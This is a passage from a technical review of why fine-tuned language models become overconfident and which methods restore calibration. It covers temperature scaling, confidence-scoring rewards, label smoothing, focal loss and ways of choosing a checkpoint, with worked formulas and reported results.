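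With RCFT, accuracy rose much further, from 62% to 83% for the Tulu model, but ECE was higher than with CFT. Such a large gain from 3,000 questions is surprising, and it didn't carry over to ARC-Challenge, where the RCFT and CFT models were about equally accurate. The penalty also takes its accuracy targets from the training questions, so once a model has memorised those questions, the targets approach 100% and no longer hold confidence down.

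Xiao and colleagues explain the difference between the two methods with a theory of two regimes. They define a target model as the most accurate one that still has an ECE of zero. They then measure how far another model's probabilities are from the target's, averaged over questions and options, and call this the target calibration error (TCE). They prove that

classwise ECE ≤ TCE

and that, at any given accuracy, some model exists for which

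TCE ≤ 2 × |target's accuracy − model's accuracy|

Suppose the target's accuracy is 60%. A model with 50% accuracy is in the "calibratable" regime, where its ECE could be anywhere from zero to 20 points, and further training could bring it to zero without lowering accuracy. A model with 70% accuracy is in the "non-calibratable" regime, where ECE must be above zero, because the target is defined so that no model more accurate than it is perfectly calibrated. The paper places models that have just finished preference training in the first regime and the RCFT models in the second.

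Xiao and colleagues' theory is useful as a description of their experiments but hard to accept as a general law. A model that always states its average accuracy as its confidence has a confidence ECE of zero, however accurate it is, so high accuracy alone can't make calibration impossible. Any trade-off must come from what a particular network can learn with a particular training method. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to calculate the threshold for a given architecture.

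### How supervised fine-tuning can repair calibration

Supervised fine-tuning lowered ECE to 3.4 points in *Know When You're Wrong* and to between 2.4 and 6.5 points with CFT. But the same kind of training left models almost certain of every answer in the multiple-choice experiments described earlier. Several differences help explain this.

The models here started out more overconfident, with ECEs of 14 to 20 points, than those Xie, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, which were mostly base models with little overconfidence to lose. Cross-entropy strongly penalizes confident wrong answers, so early training could lower these models' confidence.

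The training was also gentler. Xie, Liu and Yao trained on about 35,000 examples for 1,600 steps with a batch size of 32, which is roughly one and a half epochs, so the model had little chance to memorise them. Xiao and colleagues used five epochs, but with a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶. Ruan and colleagues, whose models became overconfident over ten epochs, got their best results with rates 4 to 40 times as high. Since memorisation depends on the learning rate as well as the number of epochs, five epochs at a low rate may do less harm than two at a high rate. Batch sizes also differed, so this comparison is only approximate.

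For maths and trivia, Xie, Liu and Yao also trained the confidence score directly. Their data included the question "Is this answer correct?" about right and wrong answers from the model, labelled with the correct "Yes" or "No". Cross-entropy on those labels is lowest when the model's probability of "Yes" matches the chance that the answer is correct. The GRPO training used the same kind of question, but its reward depended only on whether the model's verdict was right, which favours a confident "Yes" or "No".

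The self-generated labels mainly protected accuracy. For maths problems, the researchers sampled solutions from the model and kept one that reached the right answer. Training on these solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K from 92.5% to 94.6%, whereas training on the dataset's own solutions cut it to 83.1%. A fall that large could easily have made the model overconfident, even if its confidence hadn't changed. But training on a model's own answers doesn't guarantee good calibration. In experiments by Sumit and colleagues, doing so repeatedly raised the model's confidence.

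Xie, Liu and Yao conclude that maximum likelihood training, which is equivalent to cross-entropy training, naturally promotes calibration. This holds as long as the training data represent the task and the model has not memorised them. They report results only for the model after 1,600 steps, on the seven benchmarks it was trained for, so this doesn't rule out a later rise in ECE. Nakkiran and colleagues offer some independent support, finding that in one family of models built on Mistral 7B, the version with only supervised fine-tuning stayed better calibrated than the one trained with DPO.

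### Rewards that score confidence

If the reward causes the problem, changing the reward might fix it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model give an answer and then state its confidence q as a number between 0 and 1. Their reward subtracts a Brier score:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer at full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer at full confidence earns −1, and a wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0.

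If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 100% confidence earns an average reward of 0.40, while stating 70% earns 0.49. Stating the true chance, p, always earns the highest average reward, which is p². Because p² rises with p, the model also earns the most by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

This wouldn't work with every proper score. With a logarithmic penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn an average reward of −0.19 if the model stated 50% confidence. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0, so the model would be rewarded more for answering wrongly. Damani and colleagues proved that their guarantee holds for proper scores whose penalty has a suitable upper bound, which the logarithmic penalty lacks.

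They trained Qwen2.5-7B from its base version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They had removed some of the necessary paragraphs, so that the model couldn't always know the answer. They named their method RLCR, and compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on right and wrong answers. The last two columns give averages over six datasets that were not in the training:

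| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.7% | 53 points | 53.3% | 40 points |
| Ordinary reward | 63.0% | 37 points | 53.9% | 46 points |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 3 points | 56.2% | 21 points |

With the ordinary reward, ECE fell on HotpotQA because accuracy rose by 23 points, and it increased on the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed. In both cases ECE equalled the error rate and AUROC was 0.50, so the model must have stated close to 100% confidence almost every time.

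On HotpotQA, however, the ordinary model's token probabilities still ranked its answers fairly well. The average probability of the tokens in an answer had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly better than the 0.69 of RLCR's stated confidence. But the probabilities were far too high, with an ECE of 36 points, because the model had usually reached an answer in its reasoning before it wrote the final version.

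Most of the improvement came from RLCR's reward, although RLCR models also write a short analysis of their uncertainty before they state their confidence. Asking the ordinary model for the same analysis lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 37 points to 34. Leaving the analysis out of RLCR's answers raised its ECE from 3 points to 9.

An ECE of 21 points on unfamiliar datasets is still high, and the model sometimes stated high confidence in several contradictory answers to one question. A successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), keeps the Brier penalty and uses confidence stated during the model's reasoning as well as at the end.

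### Confidence stated in words

Damani and colleagues cite work by Xiong and colleagues, first released in 2023, which found that language models were overconfident when they put their confidence into words. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that for models trained with RLHF, stated confidence was better calibrated than the probabilities of their answers. Both findings can be true, because stated confidence can be too high and still be closer to the models' accuracy than probabilities that RLHF has pushed towards 100%.

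Newer measurements show that post-training affects stated confidence as well. Averaging the results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues over their six models gives these ECEs, in percentage points:

| Confidence score | Base models | Instruction-tuned models in chat format |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 10 | 29 |
| Stated percentage | 39 | 61 |
| Verbal scale | 34 | 50 |

As before, rating all four options inflates these figures, but the columns can still be compared fairly, and they show increases of 16 to 22 points. Base models already gave poor results when asked for a percentage, so post-training made an existing weakness worse.

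The reward model may be part of the cause. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that reward models often give higher scores to confident-sounding responses, whether or not they are correct. A language model trained to score well with such a reward model would learn to sound certain. Xiong and colleagues suggested another possible cause, that models imitate the way people express confidence.

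Longer reasoning doesn't reliably improve calibration. Damani and colleagues cite evidence from earlier work that deeper reasoning can make models more overconfident, but also that models can improve their calibration by reflecting on their own reasoning.

Benchmarks also encourage overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing Kalai and colleagues (2025), point out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average than "I don't know", so developers who train for high scores also train their models to guess.

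The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions a model didn't answer correctly and measures how often it guessed instead of declining to answer. It calls this share the "hallucination rate". This rate is not a calibration error. A model that always guessed, was right 10% of the time and stated 10% confidence in each guess would be perfectly calibrated, but its hallucination rate would be 100%.

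## Does the overconfidence do harm, and which checkpoint should be kept?

Overconfidence does little harm if a system uses only the model's top answer, but it does harm when someone acts on the model's confidence, and it makes repeated sampling less useful. The best checkpoint therefore depends on what the model is for.

### The case that it is harmless

Howard and Whitaker argued that a rising validation loss doesn't mean a model is overfitting in practice. They wrote that people generally care about accuracy and that "it's fine if the model is over-confident". Their contest scored only the ranking of the options, so it could not penalise overconfidence.

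Their argument is stronger if developers can correct the probabilities after training, which Howard and Whitaker didn't discuss. Because temperature scaling leaves accuracy unchanged, a developer could train for accuracy and then correct the confidence by adjusting a single number, the temperature.

A translation experiment by Mukhoti and colleagues also supports the argument. They trained three English-to-German models with different loss functions. They expected better calibration to improve the translations because the software compares candidates by their token probabilities. The models' ECE ranged from 1.7 to 10.2 points, but their BLEU scores, which measure overlap with reference translations on a scale of 0 to 100, ranged only from 26.3 to 26.4. Correcting the worst-calibrated model with a fitted temperature cut its ECE to 2.6 points and lowered its BLEU by 0.1.

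### A threshold that stops catching errors

Suppose a company lets a model answer customers' questions when it is confident and passes the rest to a person, who always gets them right. If a wrong answer costs ten times as much as the person's time on one question, the model should answer only when its chance of error is below 10%, so the company sets the threshold at 90% confidence.

The table compares the early and late checkpoints from the worked example, which both get 80 of 100 questions right. The last column uses the late checkpoint's relabelled confidences, 83% instead of 99% and 50% instead of 75%. Each question sent to the person carries a penalty of 1.

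| | Early | Late | Late, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model answers | 50 | 90 | 0 |
| Wrong answers sent to customers | 2 | 15 | 0 |
| Questions passed to the person | 50 | 10 | 100 |
| Total cost | 70 | 160 | 100 |

The threshold catches 18 of the 20 errors with the early checkpoint but only five with the late one, because the other 15 have a confidence of 99%. The company would save money by switching the model off and passing every question to the person. Raising the threshold wouldn't help, since 75 right answers also have a confidence of 99%.

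Correcting the confidences prevents the expensive mistakes, but the cost stays above 70 because the late checkpoint is worse at ranking its answers. If the person had time to check exactly 50 questions, they would find 18 errors using the early checkpoint's ranking, about 12 using the late checkpoint's, and ten by choosing at random.

The outcome is better if training has only enlarged the logits. On two-option questions, tripling the early checkpoint's logits turns 95% into 99.99% and 75% into 96%, so ten errors pass the 90% threshold instead of two. Raising the threshold to 98% restores the original result exactly. The argument that developers can fix confidence later therefore holds only if training preserves the ranking of answers by confidence, which accuracy doesn't measure.

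One of Mukhoti and colleagues' image classifiers gave 96% of the CIFAR-10 test images a confidence of at least 99%, and about 315 of those 9,593 predictions were wrong. After temperature scaling, confidence that high was trustworthy but rare. Only 733 images still reached it, and about two of those predictions were wrong.

Overconfidence can change the chosen answer when a system averages the probabilities of several models. Suppose a question has two options, and two models each give the right one a probability of 70%, while a third model prefers the wrong one. If the third model gives the wrong option 80%, the right option averages 53% and the system chooses it. If the third model gives the wrong option 99%, the right option averages 47% and the system chooses the wrong one. The third model's own answer is wrong in both cases. Counting votes would avoid this problem, and correcting each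 model's temperature before averaging would reduce it.

### Finding right answers after fine-tuning

*Confident in a Confidence Score* tested whether confidence could help a system decide when to show an answer and when to flag it for review. The researchers fine-tuned six models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and used AUROC to measure how well 12 confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. They report that AUROC fell in 35 of the 72 combinations of model and score, though counting the individual results gives 37. For two of the models, the comparison starts after one epoch of fine-tuning instead of before fine-tuning.

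The paper concludes that fine-tuning substantially reduces the usefulness of confidence scores, but their usefulness fell in about half the cases, as would be expected if the scores had changed at random. The count also mixes scores with opposite signs, as the paper's tally of 216 combinations did. For average token probability alone, AUROC rose in four of the six models.

The AUROC of token probability after fine-tuning is more worrying than how much it changed. In the four largest models it was between 0.47 and 0.55, barely different from chance. In Qwen 2.5 14B it had fallen from 0.69 to 0.55. A threshold on token probability would therefore catch few errors without also rejecting many right answers.

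The researchers also rescaled each score to run from 0% to 100%, so that an interface could show users the estimated chance that an answer was right. This doesn't calibrate the scores, because the highest score becomes 100% no matter how often answers with that score are wrong.

### What else changed between epochs 3 and 10

Ruan and colleagues found other differences between the two checkpoints whose accuracy on GSM8K was almost the same (75.6% at epoch 3 and 76.4% at epoch 10). In one test, they added a short, neutral opening to each problem, such as a remark that it was a great question. Averaged over four such openings, accuracy fell by 1.5 points to 74.1% for the epoch-3 model and by 4 points to 72.4% for the epoch-10 model.

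On six sets of problems that differed more from the training data, average accuracy was 60.2% at epoch 3 and 58.1% at epoch 10. About half of this drop comes from the science and maths questions in MMLU, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so both checkpoints probably often failed to give an answer in the required form. Without that set, the average falls from 68.6% to 67.4%. Accuracy rose on one of the other five sets.

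The later model's disadvantage under repeated sampling remained when a separate model picked the best answer. Raising the sampling temperature from 1.0 to as much as 2.0 did not close the gap either.

Finally, the later model leaked more about its training data. Ruan and colleagues used the loss on an example to guess whether the model had trained on it. The AUROC of these guesses rose from 0.59 at epoch 3 to 0.72 at epoch 10. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the method identified 12% of the training examples at epoch 3 and 22% at epoch 10. This leakage would matter to anyone fine-tuning on private records.

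### Does overconfidence cause these losses?

If a model always outputs its most probable token, scaling up all its logits by the same factor can't lower its accuracy. So if accuracy falls on unfamiliar problems, training must also have changed which tokens the model ranks first. Memorisation could cause both this change and the higher confidence, and it also explains the privacy leak.

Repeated sampling is another matter, because it depends directly on the probabilities. If a model gives the right answer to a problem a probability of p, the chance that at least one of N independent samples is right is

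1 − (1 − p)^N

*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two problems. A model that is certain of the right answer to one and of a wrong answer to the other solves half of them, however many samples it draws. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 10% on both solves, on average, 10% of them with one attempt but 99.5% with 50.

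They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to answer competition maths problems without writing out any reasoning. The table gives the share of test problems with at least one right answer:

| Attempts per problem | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 5.3% | 6.5% | 7.4% |
| 16 | 30.0% | 31.4% | 28.7% | 22.9% |
| 256 | 65.2% | 64.5% | 54.5% | 44.5% |
| About 4,000 | 82.5% | 80.0% | 79.2% | 63.0% |

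The model kept improving during training when allowed one attempt, but got worse with each epoch when allowed 256 or more. Its confidence in its top answer rose throughout, and by the end only a small portion of its highly confident answers were right.

To test whether confidence was the cause, Chen and colleagues replaced the usual loss with

loss = −ln[1 − (1 − p)^N]

where p is the probability of the training answer. This rewards the model for finding the answer within N attempts. Once p is well above 1/N, the gradient almost vanishes, so training stops pushing confidence up. With N set to 256, the gradient is about 21% of its usual size when p is 1%, and practically zero when p is 5%. Models trained this way were less confident, and they did better than the ordinary model with many attempts and worse with few.

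Ordinary training did less damage when the model learned to write out its reasoning. With 64 attempts, the model solved 61.7% of the problems after three epochs and 60.9% after five. Its confidence also rose less, which fits the explanation. An approximate version of the new loss raised the five-epoch figure to 64.3% but lowered accuracy on a single attempt from 9.9% to 7.8%.

Limiting confidence largely reversed the drop in performance under repeated sampling, which is good evidence that concentrated probabilities cause it. The test is imperfect because the new loss function also reduces training on examples the model has already learned, so it may limit memorisation as well. And if large logits were the whole problem, a higher sampling temperature should have helped Ruan and colleagues' epoch-10 model more than it did, although high temperatures also introduce mistakes into long solutions.

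Ruan and colleagues came closest to testing whether overconfidence harms accuracy on unfamiliar problems when they tried another loss. It multiplies the loss on each token by 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, so tokens the model already predicts confidently contribute little. At epoch 10, perplexity was less than half that of ordinary training, and average accuracy on the six unfamiliar sets was 60.9%, slightly above its level at epoch 3. Without the MMLU questions, the average was 68.8% at both epochs. Training for ten epochs therefore doesn't have to reduce accuracy on unfamiliar problems. But this loss limits both memorisation and confidence, so we can't tell from this result which of them did the damage in ordinary training.

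### Four ways to choose a checkpoint

Ruan and colleagues compared two common rules for choosing a checkpoint, lowest validation perplexity and highest validation accuracy. The validation problems came from the same source as the training data. PiSSA is a variant of LoRA that starts from the main components of the original weights.

| Method and rule | Epoch chosen | Accuracy, familiar sets | Accuracy, unfamiliar sets |
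|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, lowest perplexity | 2 | 51.7% | 70.6% |
| LoRA, highest accuracy | 9 | 53.0% | 67.9% |
| PiSSA, lowest perplexity | 2 | 48.5% | 65.5% |
| PiSSA, highest accuracy | 10 | 51.4% | 65.5% |

(The figures for unfamiliar sets are higher than the 58% to 60% above, probably because they leave out the MMLU questions.)

With LoRA, the later checkpoint gained 1.3 points on familiar problems and lost 2.7 on unfamiliar ones, but with PiSSA it gained 3 points on familiar problems and lost nothing on unfamiliar ones. Stopping at the lowest perplexity therefore doesn't reliably protect accuracy on unfamiliar inputs. Ruan and colleagues suggest either training for one to four epochs and keeping the last checkpoint, or choosing the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy among those whose perplexity is within a certain range. They don't say how wide the range should be.

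A developer who cares about calibration might instead stop at the lowest validation ECE. Mukhoti and colleagues tried this with an image classifier in 2020, over a run of 350 epochs:

| Checkpoint with the best validation | Epoch | Test error | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 151 | 7.3% | 1.7 points |
| Loss | 153 | 6.7% | 2.3 points |
| Accuracy | 344 | 5.0% | 4.5 points |

Stopping at the best ECE led to nearly 50% more mistakes than stopping at the best accuracy. Most of the improvement in calibration could also be achieved by correcting the model after training. Temperature scaling lowered adaptive ECE from 4.3 to 2.1 points for the same kind of network trained to the end.

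Berta and colleagues turn this into a general rule: refit the temperature for each checkpoint, keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after refitting, and apply its temperature. Refitting removes the miscalibration that a single temperature can correct, so a checkpoint isn't excluded just because its logits are too large.

Berta and colleagues tested choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after refitting the temperature at every epoch. They used two image networks, with ten runs on each of three sets of photographs. The method gave a lower test loss than choosing by ordinary loss and correcting the temperature afterwards, and it did so more consistently than choosing by accuracy did. It also helped on most of the 65 tabular datasets with at least 10,000 examples, but results on smaller datasets were noisier. None of the models was a language model, and many fine-tuning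 projects have small validation sets, so the benefit for fine-tuned language models is plausible but unproven. For developers who don't want to refit a temperature every epoch, Berta and colleagues suggest choosing by the Brier score, which reacts less than cross-entropy to sharp changes in calibration.

Validation loss may be the wrong basis for choosing a checkpoint when responses are open-ended. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes fine-tuning GPT-3 for 16 epochs on responses written by people, although the models had overfitted on validation loss after one. The researchers continued because human ratings and scores from a reward model kept improving, and they chose the final checkpoint by its reward score. This was reasonable because a good response can differ from the reference, but neither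 human ratings nor reward scores test calibration.

### Checkpoints that go on to reinforcement learning

The checkpoint that scores best after fine-tuning may be a poor starting point for reinforcement learning. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models of up to 12 billion parameters through both stages. In one set of Llama 3 8B runs, accuracy after fine-tuning explained only 43% of the variation in final accuracy. With Mistral NeMo 12B, accuracy after fine-tuning improved for up to four epochs on the same data, but accuracy after reinforcement learning stopped improving at two.

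The likely reason is the same loss of variety that makes repeated sampling less useful. GRPO can learn from a problem only if at least one sampled answer is right, so it has nothing to reinforce when the model keeps repeating one wrong answer.

Kang and colleagues found two better predictors of the final result: the loss on held-out reasoning examples and the share of problems the model solves at least once in many attempts. They advise ruling out any checkpoint that has both lower accuracy and higher held-out loss than another. Some repetition can still be useful, since in most of their experiments two epochs on half the examples worked better than one epoch on all of them, both before and after reinforcement learning.

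*EvoLM* (2025) reports a similar limit after fine-tuning a small model on 100,000 examples for one to 32 epochs. Scores on familiar tasks levelled off at about eight epochs, and too many epochs could lower scores on unfamiliar tasks and limit the gains from reinforcement learning. Some developers already choose their checkpoints accordingly. *SignalReasoner* (2026) trained a model for maths problems in signal processing. The model's validation loss fell from 1.01 to 0.68, then rose slightly to 0.71. The team started reinforcement learning from an intermediate checkpoint to keep the model's answers varied enough for exploration.

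### A rule for each use

If a system uses only the answers, developers should keep the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, measured on final answers with as many samples per question as the system will draw. When several checkpoints score too close to tell apart, the earliest is the safest choice. On GSM8K's 1,319 test problems, a score of 76% has a standard error of 1.2 points, so epoch 10's lead of 0.8 points over epoch 3 is too small to justify accepting the later checkpoint's other weaknesses.

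If people or software will act on the model's confidence, the better choice is the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss after refitting the temperature. For long answers, loss on a reference solution can mislead, so developers should compare checkpoints with similar accuracy by the AUROC of the confidence score the system will use. They then need to refit the temperature and set the threshold again for the chosen checkpoint, using held-out questions that were not used to choose it.

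If a model will face unfamiliar inputs, its validation set has to include questions from a different source than the training data. In Ruan and colleagues' LoRA and PiSSA runs, accuracy on unfamiliar sets was highest after the first epoch, at 71.3% and 68.0%, before either rule would have stopped training. Without such questions, the first or second epoch is the best guess, though the evidence is only two runs on maths problems. Confidence should be checked on these questions too, because a temperature fitted on familiar data doesn't calibrate a model on a different kind of data, as Mukhoti and colleagues note from earlier work. Developers should also save a checkpoint after every epoch. A service that keeps only the last three, as OpenAI's does, would have deleted the best one long before a ten-epoch run ended.

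## Which methods reduce the overconfidence, and what do they cost?

Several methods cut calibration error by half or more at little cost in accuracy. The cheapest, temperature scaling, corrects the probabilities after training. Others change the loss so that confidence grows less in the first place, or combine the predictions of several sets of weights. Most of them leave larger errors on questions unlike the training data, and their developers have rarely checked whether confidence also becomes better at separating right answers from wrong ones. (Earlier sections covered early stopping, Xiao and colleagues' extra round of fine-tuning, and rewards that score stated confidence.)

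### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling corrects a model's probabilities with the fitted temperature T, the number that gives the lowest loss on held-out questions:

probability of option k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces temperature scaling to the statistician Cox, who used it in 1958 to test whether probabilities were calibrated. Guo and colleagues made it the standard way to calibrate neural networks in 2017.

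For the late checkpoint in the worked example, with four options per question, the best T was about 2.1. When the model is 99% confident, its top logit is 5.69 above each of the other three. Dividing the logits by 2.1 cuts that gap to 2.71 and the confidence to 83%, which matches the accuracy of those answers. The answers at 75% confidence drop to 49%, and half of them are right. ECE falls from 16.6 points to 0.2. A real result would be less neat, because the temperature would be fitted on one set of questions and tested on another.

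Dividing the logits by a positive number keeps them in the same order, so the chosen answer and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro proved that no other linear rescaling guarantees this. Matrix scaling, a more flexible method, multiplies the logits by a matrix and adds a constant to each, which means fitting 20 numbers when there are four options. It could correct a bias toward one answer letter, but it can also change the model's answers, and it easily overfits a small held-out set.

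Scaling with a single temperature can't lower confidence on wrong answers without also lowering it on right ones. The late checkpoint gave 99% confidence to 75 right answers and 15 wrong ones, and scaling lowers all 90 to 83%. Average confidence falls from 93% to 75% on the wrong answers and from 97.5% to 81% on the right ones.

Fitting T is easy because the held-out loss has a single minimum, provided the model gets at least one held-out question wrong. If it gets them all right, the loss keeps falling as T approaches zero, and the correction makes the model completely certain. This can happen by chance in a small set, since a model with 97% accuracy has about a 9% chance of answering 80 questions without a mistake. Mattei and Loureiro's safeguard is to forbid any T below 1.

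The method needs some labelled questions and almost no computing, and it works even if a developer can see only the options' probabilities and not the logits. Its benefit for fine-tuned language models has varied. In *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, it lowered Llama3-8B's ECE on all five multiple-choice tasks, but only by 12% to 25%, with ECE on ARC-Challenge falling from 16.5 points to 12.3. It removed 40% to 60% of the error in Xiao and colleagues' tests on assistants. In a 2020 study by Mukhoti and colleagues, it cut one image classifier's ECE from 17.5 points to 3.4. A well-fitted temperature normally brings average confidence close to accuracy, so the 12 points left on ARC-Challenge may be due more to a poorly fitted temperature than to a limit of the method.

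### When the questions change

Guo and colleagues assumed that the held-out questions and the later ones come from the same source. If they don't, the temperature can be wrong. Suppose the late checkpoint is tested on a new subject, and only 60% of the answers it gives with 99% confidence are right. Temperature scaling still lowers the 99% to 83%, so the model is overconfident by 23 points on those answers.

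*Towards Objective Fine-tuning* tested this in two ways. The researchers first fine-tuned Llama3-8B on OpenBookQA and tried it on other multiple-choice questions. The temperature from OpenBookQA still helped a little, lowering ECE on psychology questions, for example, from 23.4 points to 21.3.

They also fine-tuned the model on open-ended medical questions and fitted the temperature to answers of several words. On ARC-Challenge, where the model chooses among four options, this temperature raised ECE from 6.9 points to 58.6, with accuracy unchanged at 74%. If the model was underconfident throughout, its average confidence must have been about 15%. The top one of four options can't have less than 25% of their total probability, so the software probably measured confidence over the whole vocabulary. The change in answer format may have contributed to the failure as much as the change in subject.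 Either way, developers need to refit the temperature whenever the type of question changes.

### Label smoothing, focal loss and entropy penalties

Ordinary fine-tuning pushes the probability of the labelled option towards 100%. Label smoothing lowers that target by spreading a small share of the probability, ε, over all K options:

loss = −Σ target_k × ln p_k

target_k = 1 − ε + ε/K for the labelled option, and ε/K for the others

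With four options and an ε of 5%, the targets are 96.25% for the labelled option and 1.25% for each of the others. The gradient on each logit becomes p_k − target_k, so training pushes the labelled option's probability back down once it passes 96.25%.

Label smoothing stops the logits from growing without limit, but it sets the same high confidence target, 96%, for every question. When Xie and colleagues used it on Llama3-8B, ECE on ARC-Challenge fell only from 17.2 points to 15.2, and accuracy fell from 81.3% to 79.8%. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 95%, close to the target. Label smoothing worked much better on Qwen3-8B-Base, where ECE fell from 8.1 points to 3.5, because Qwen answers 92% of these questions correctly and the target is close to that accuracy.

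A variant, margin-based label smoothing, penalises the gap between the top logit and another logit only when it exceeds a margin m:

loss = cross-entropy + γ × Σ max(0, top logit − z_k − m)

Xie and colleagues set the margin to 10. On a four-option question, a gap of 10 between the top logit and each of the others means 99.99% confidence, so the penalty rarely applied. With this penalty, ECE on ARC-Challenge averaged 12.2 points, with a standard deviation of 10.5 across three random seeds. A smaller margin might have worked better.

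Focal loss leaves the target at 100% but weakens the push towards it:

loss = −(1 − p)^γ × ln p

where p is the probability of the true answer. Mukhoti and colleagues showed that its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

g = (1 − p)^γ − γ × p × (1 − p)^(γ−1) × ln p

With γ set to 2, g is 1.15 when p is 20%, 0.60 at 50%, 0.03 at 90% and 0.0003 at 99%. The gradient is therefore slightly larger than usual when the model gives the answer a low probability, and close to zero once that probability is high. If γ is 7 or more, the gradient nearly vanishes when p is around 50%, before the model has learned the answer, and training fails.

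Focal loss can also make a model underconfident, because it is not a proper loss. In the earlier example of questions where A is right 70% of the time, focal loss with a γ of 2 is lowest when the model gives A a probability of about 58%. This may offset some of the overconfidence from memorising, but the two errors are not guaranteed to be the same size.

In Mukhoti and colleagues' 2020 tests on small text classifiers, focal loss with a γ of 3 lowered ECE from 17.9 points to 8.7 on sorting newsgroup posts by topic, but the error rate rose from 26.7% to 29.3%. On judging whether film reviews were positive, ECE rose from 7.4 points to 16.1. The best temperature for the film-review model was 0.5, which means its logits were too small. Xie and colleagues found that focal loss lowered Llama3-8B's ECE on ARC-Challenge to 13.0 points, at 80.9% accuracy.

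An entropy penalty acts on the whole spread of probabilities:

loss = cross-entropy − β × H(p), where H(p) = −Σ p_k × ln p_k

H is the entropy of the option probabilities, so the extra term rewards the model for staying less certain. Focal loss has a similar effect. Mukhoti and colleagues proved that focal loss is always at least as large as a measure of the prediction's distance from the label, minus γ × H(p), so lowering the loss tends to keep entropy high.

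The reweighted loss that Ruan and colleagues used for worked solutions, described earlier, is focal loss with a γ of 1 applied to each token. At epoch 10 it gave the same accuracy on GSM8K as ordinary training. When they drew several solutions per problem, the model trained with this loss solved more problems at epoch 10 than at epoch 3, whereas with ordinary training it solved fewer. They did not measure ECE for this method, so its effect on calibration is unknown.

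The only extra labelled data these losses need is what a developer uses to choose ε, γ or β, and they don't slow the finished model.

### CogCalib and EUA-Cal

CogCalib, the method proposed in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, adds a penalty only on questions that the model already gets right:

loss = cross-entropy + α × penalty, if the loss on the true answer is at most t

loss = cross-entropy, otherwise

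The penalty can be label smoothing, the margin version or the entropy term. The researchers use a low loss as a sign that the model knows the answer, because sampling 170 answers per question, as they did before training, would be far too slow during training. At intervals, such as every epoch, the program tests the model on 80 to 1,000 questions from the training data and resets the loss threshold t to the value that best separates right answers from wrong ones. This method sorted about 99% of multiple-choice questions and 84% of open-ended ones correctly.

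The researchers report that ECE in their Llama3-8B experiments was on average 57% lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. On ARC-Challenge, ECE fell from 16.5 points to between 4.2 and 7.4, depending on the penalty. Accuracy on the five multiple-choice tasks ranged from 0.6 points lower to 2.3 points higher. Accuracy fell when the researchers applied the penalty to every question, or to the same number of questions as before but chosen at random. They traced the loss to questions the model had not yet learned, where the penalty interferes with learning the answer.

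CogCalib classifies a question as "known" based on the model's current state, so questions learned during fine-tuning also count. Its success is therefore good evidence for waiting until the model has learned an answer before restraining its confidence, but weaker evidence that knowledge from pre-training causes the overconfidence.

EUA-Cal, by Xie and colleagues, sets a different ceiling for each question. It keeps a copy of the model from early in training and penalises later probabilities for drifting away from that copy's:

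loss = cross-entropy + α × Σ early_k × ln(early_k / p_k) + β × Σ proto_k × ln(proto_k / p_k)

Here early_k is the probability the early copy gave to option k. The last term uses a second set of early probabilities, proto_k. For each answer letter, the program averages the early copy's internal representations of the training questions with that answer, then computes proto_k from how close each question's representation is to each average.

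The effect of the first penalty is easiest to see with the second left out. The loss on a training question is then lowest at

p_k = (label_k + α × early_k) / (1 + α)

where label_k is 1 for the labelled option and 0 for the others. Set α to 0.3. If the early copy gave the right answer 98%, the target is 99.5%, but if it gave only 40%, the target is 86%. This is label smoothing with more smoothing on the questions that the model found hard before it could memorise them.

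On ARC-Challenge, the first penalty alone reduced Llama3-8B's ECE from 17.2 points to 7.5, the second alone reduced it to 7.8, and both together reduced it to 3.6. Accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 81.3% for ordinary training, a difference smaller than the variation between seeds. With a late checkpoint as the reference, ECE was 9.7 points. The best reference for this dataset was the pre-trained model before any fine-tuning, so a developer may not need to search for the right early checkpoint. Apart from any such search, the method requires one extra pass over the training data to record the early probabilities and representations, plus some tuning of α and β.

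### Averaging over several sets of weights

An ensemble fine-tunes several copies of a model and averages their probabilities:

p = (p_1 + p_2 + … + p_M) / M

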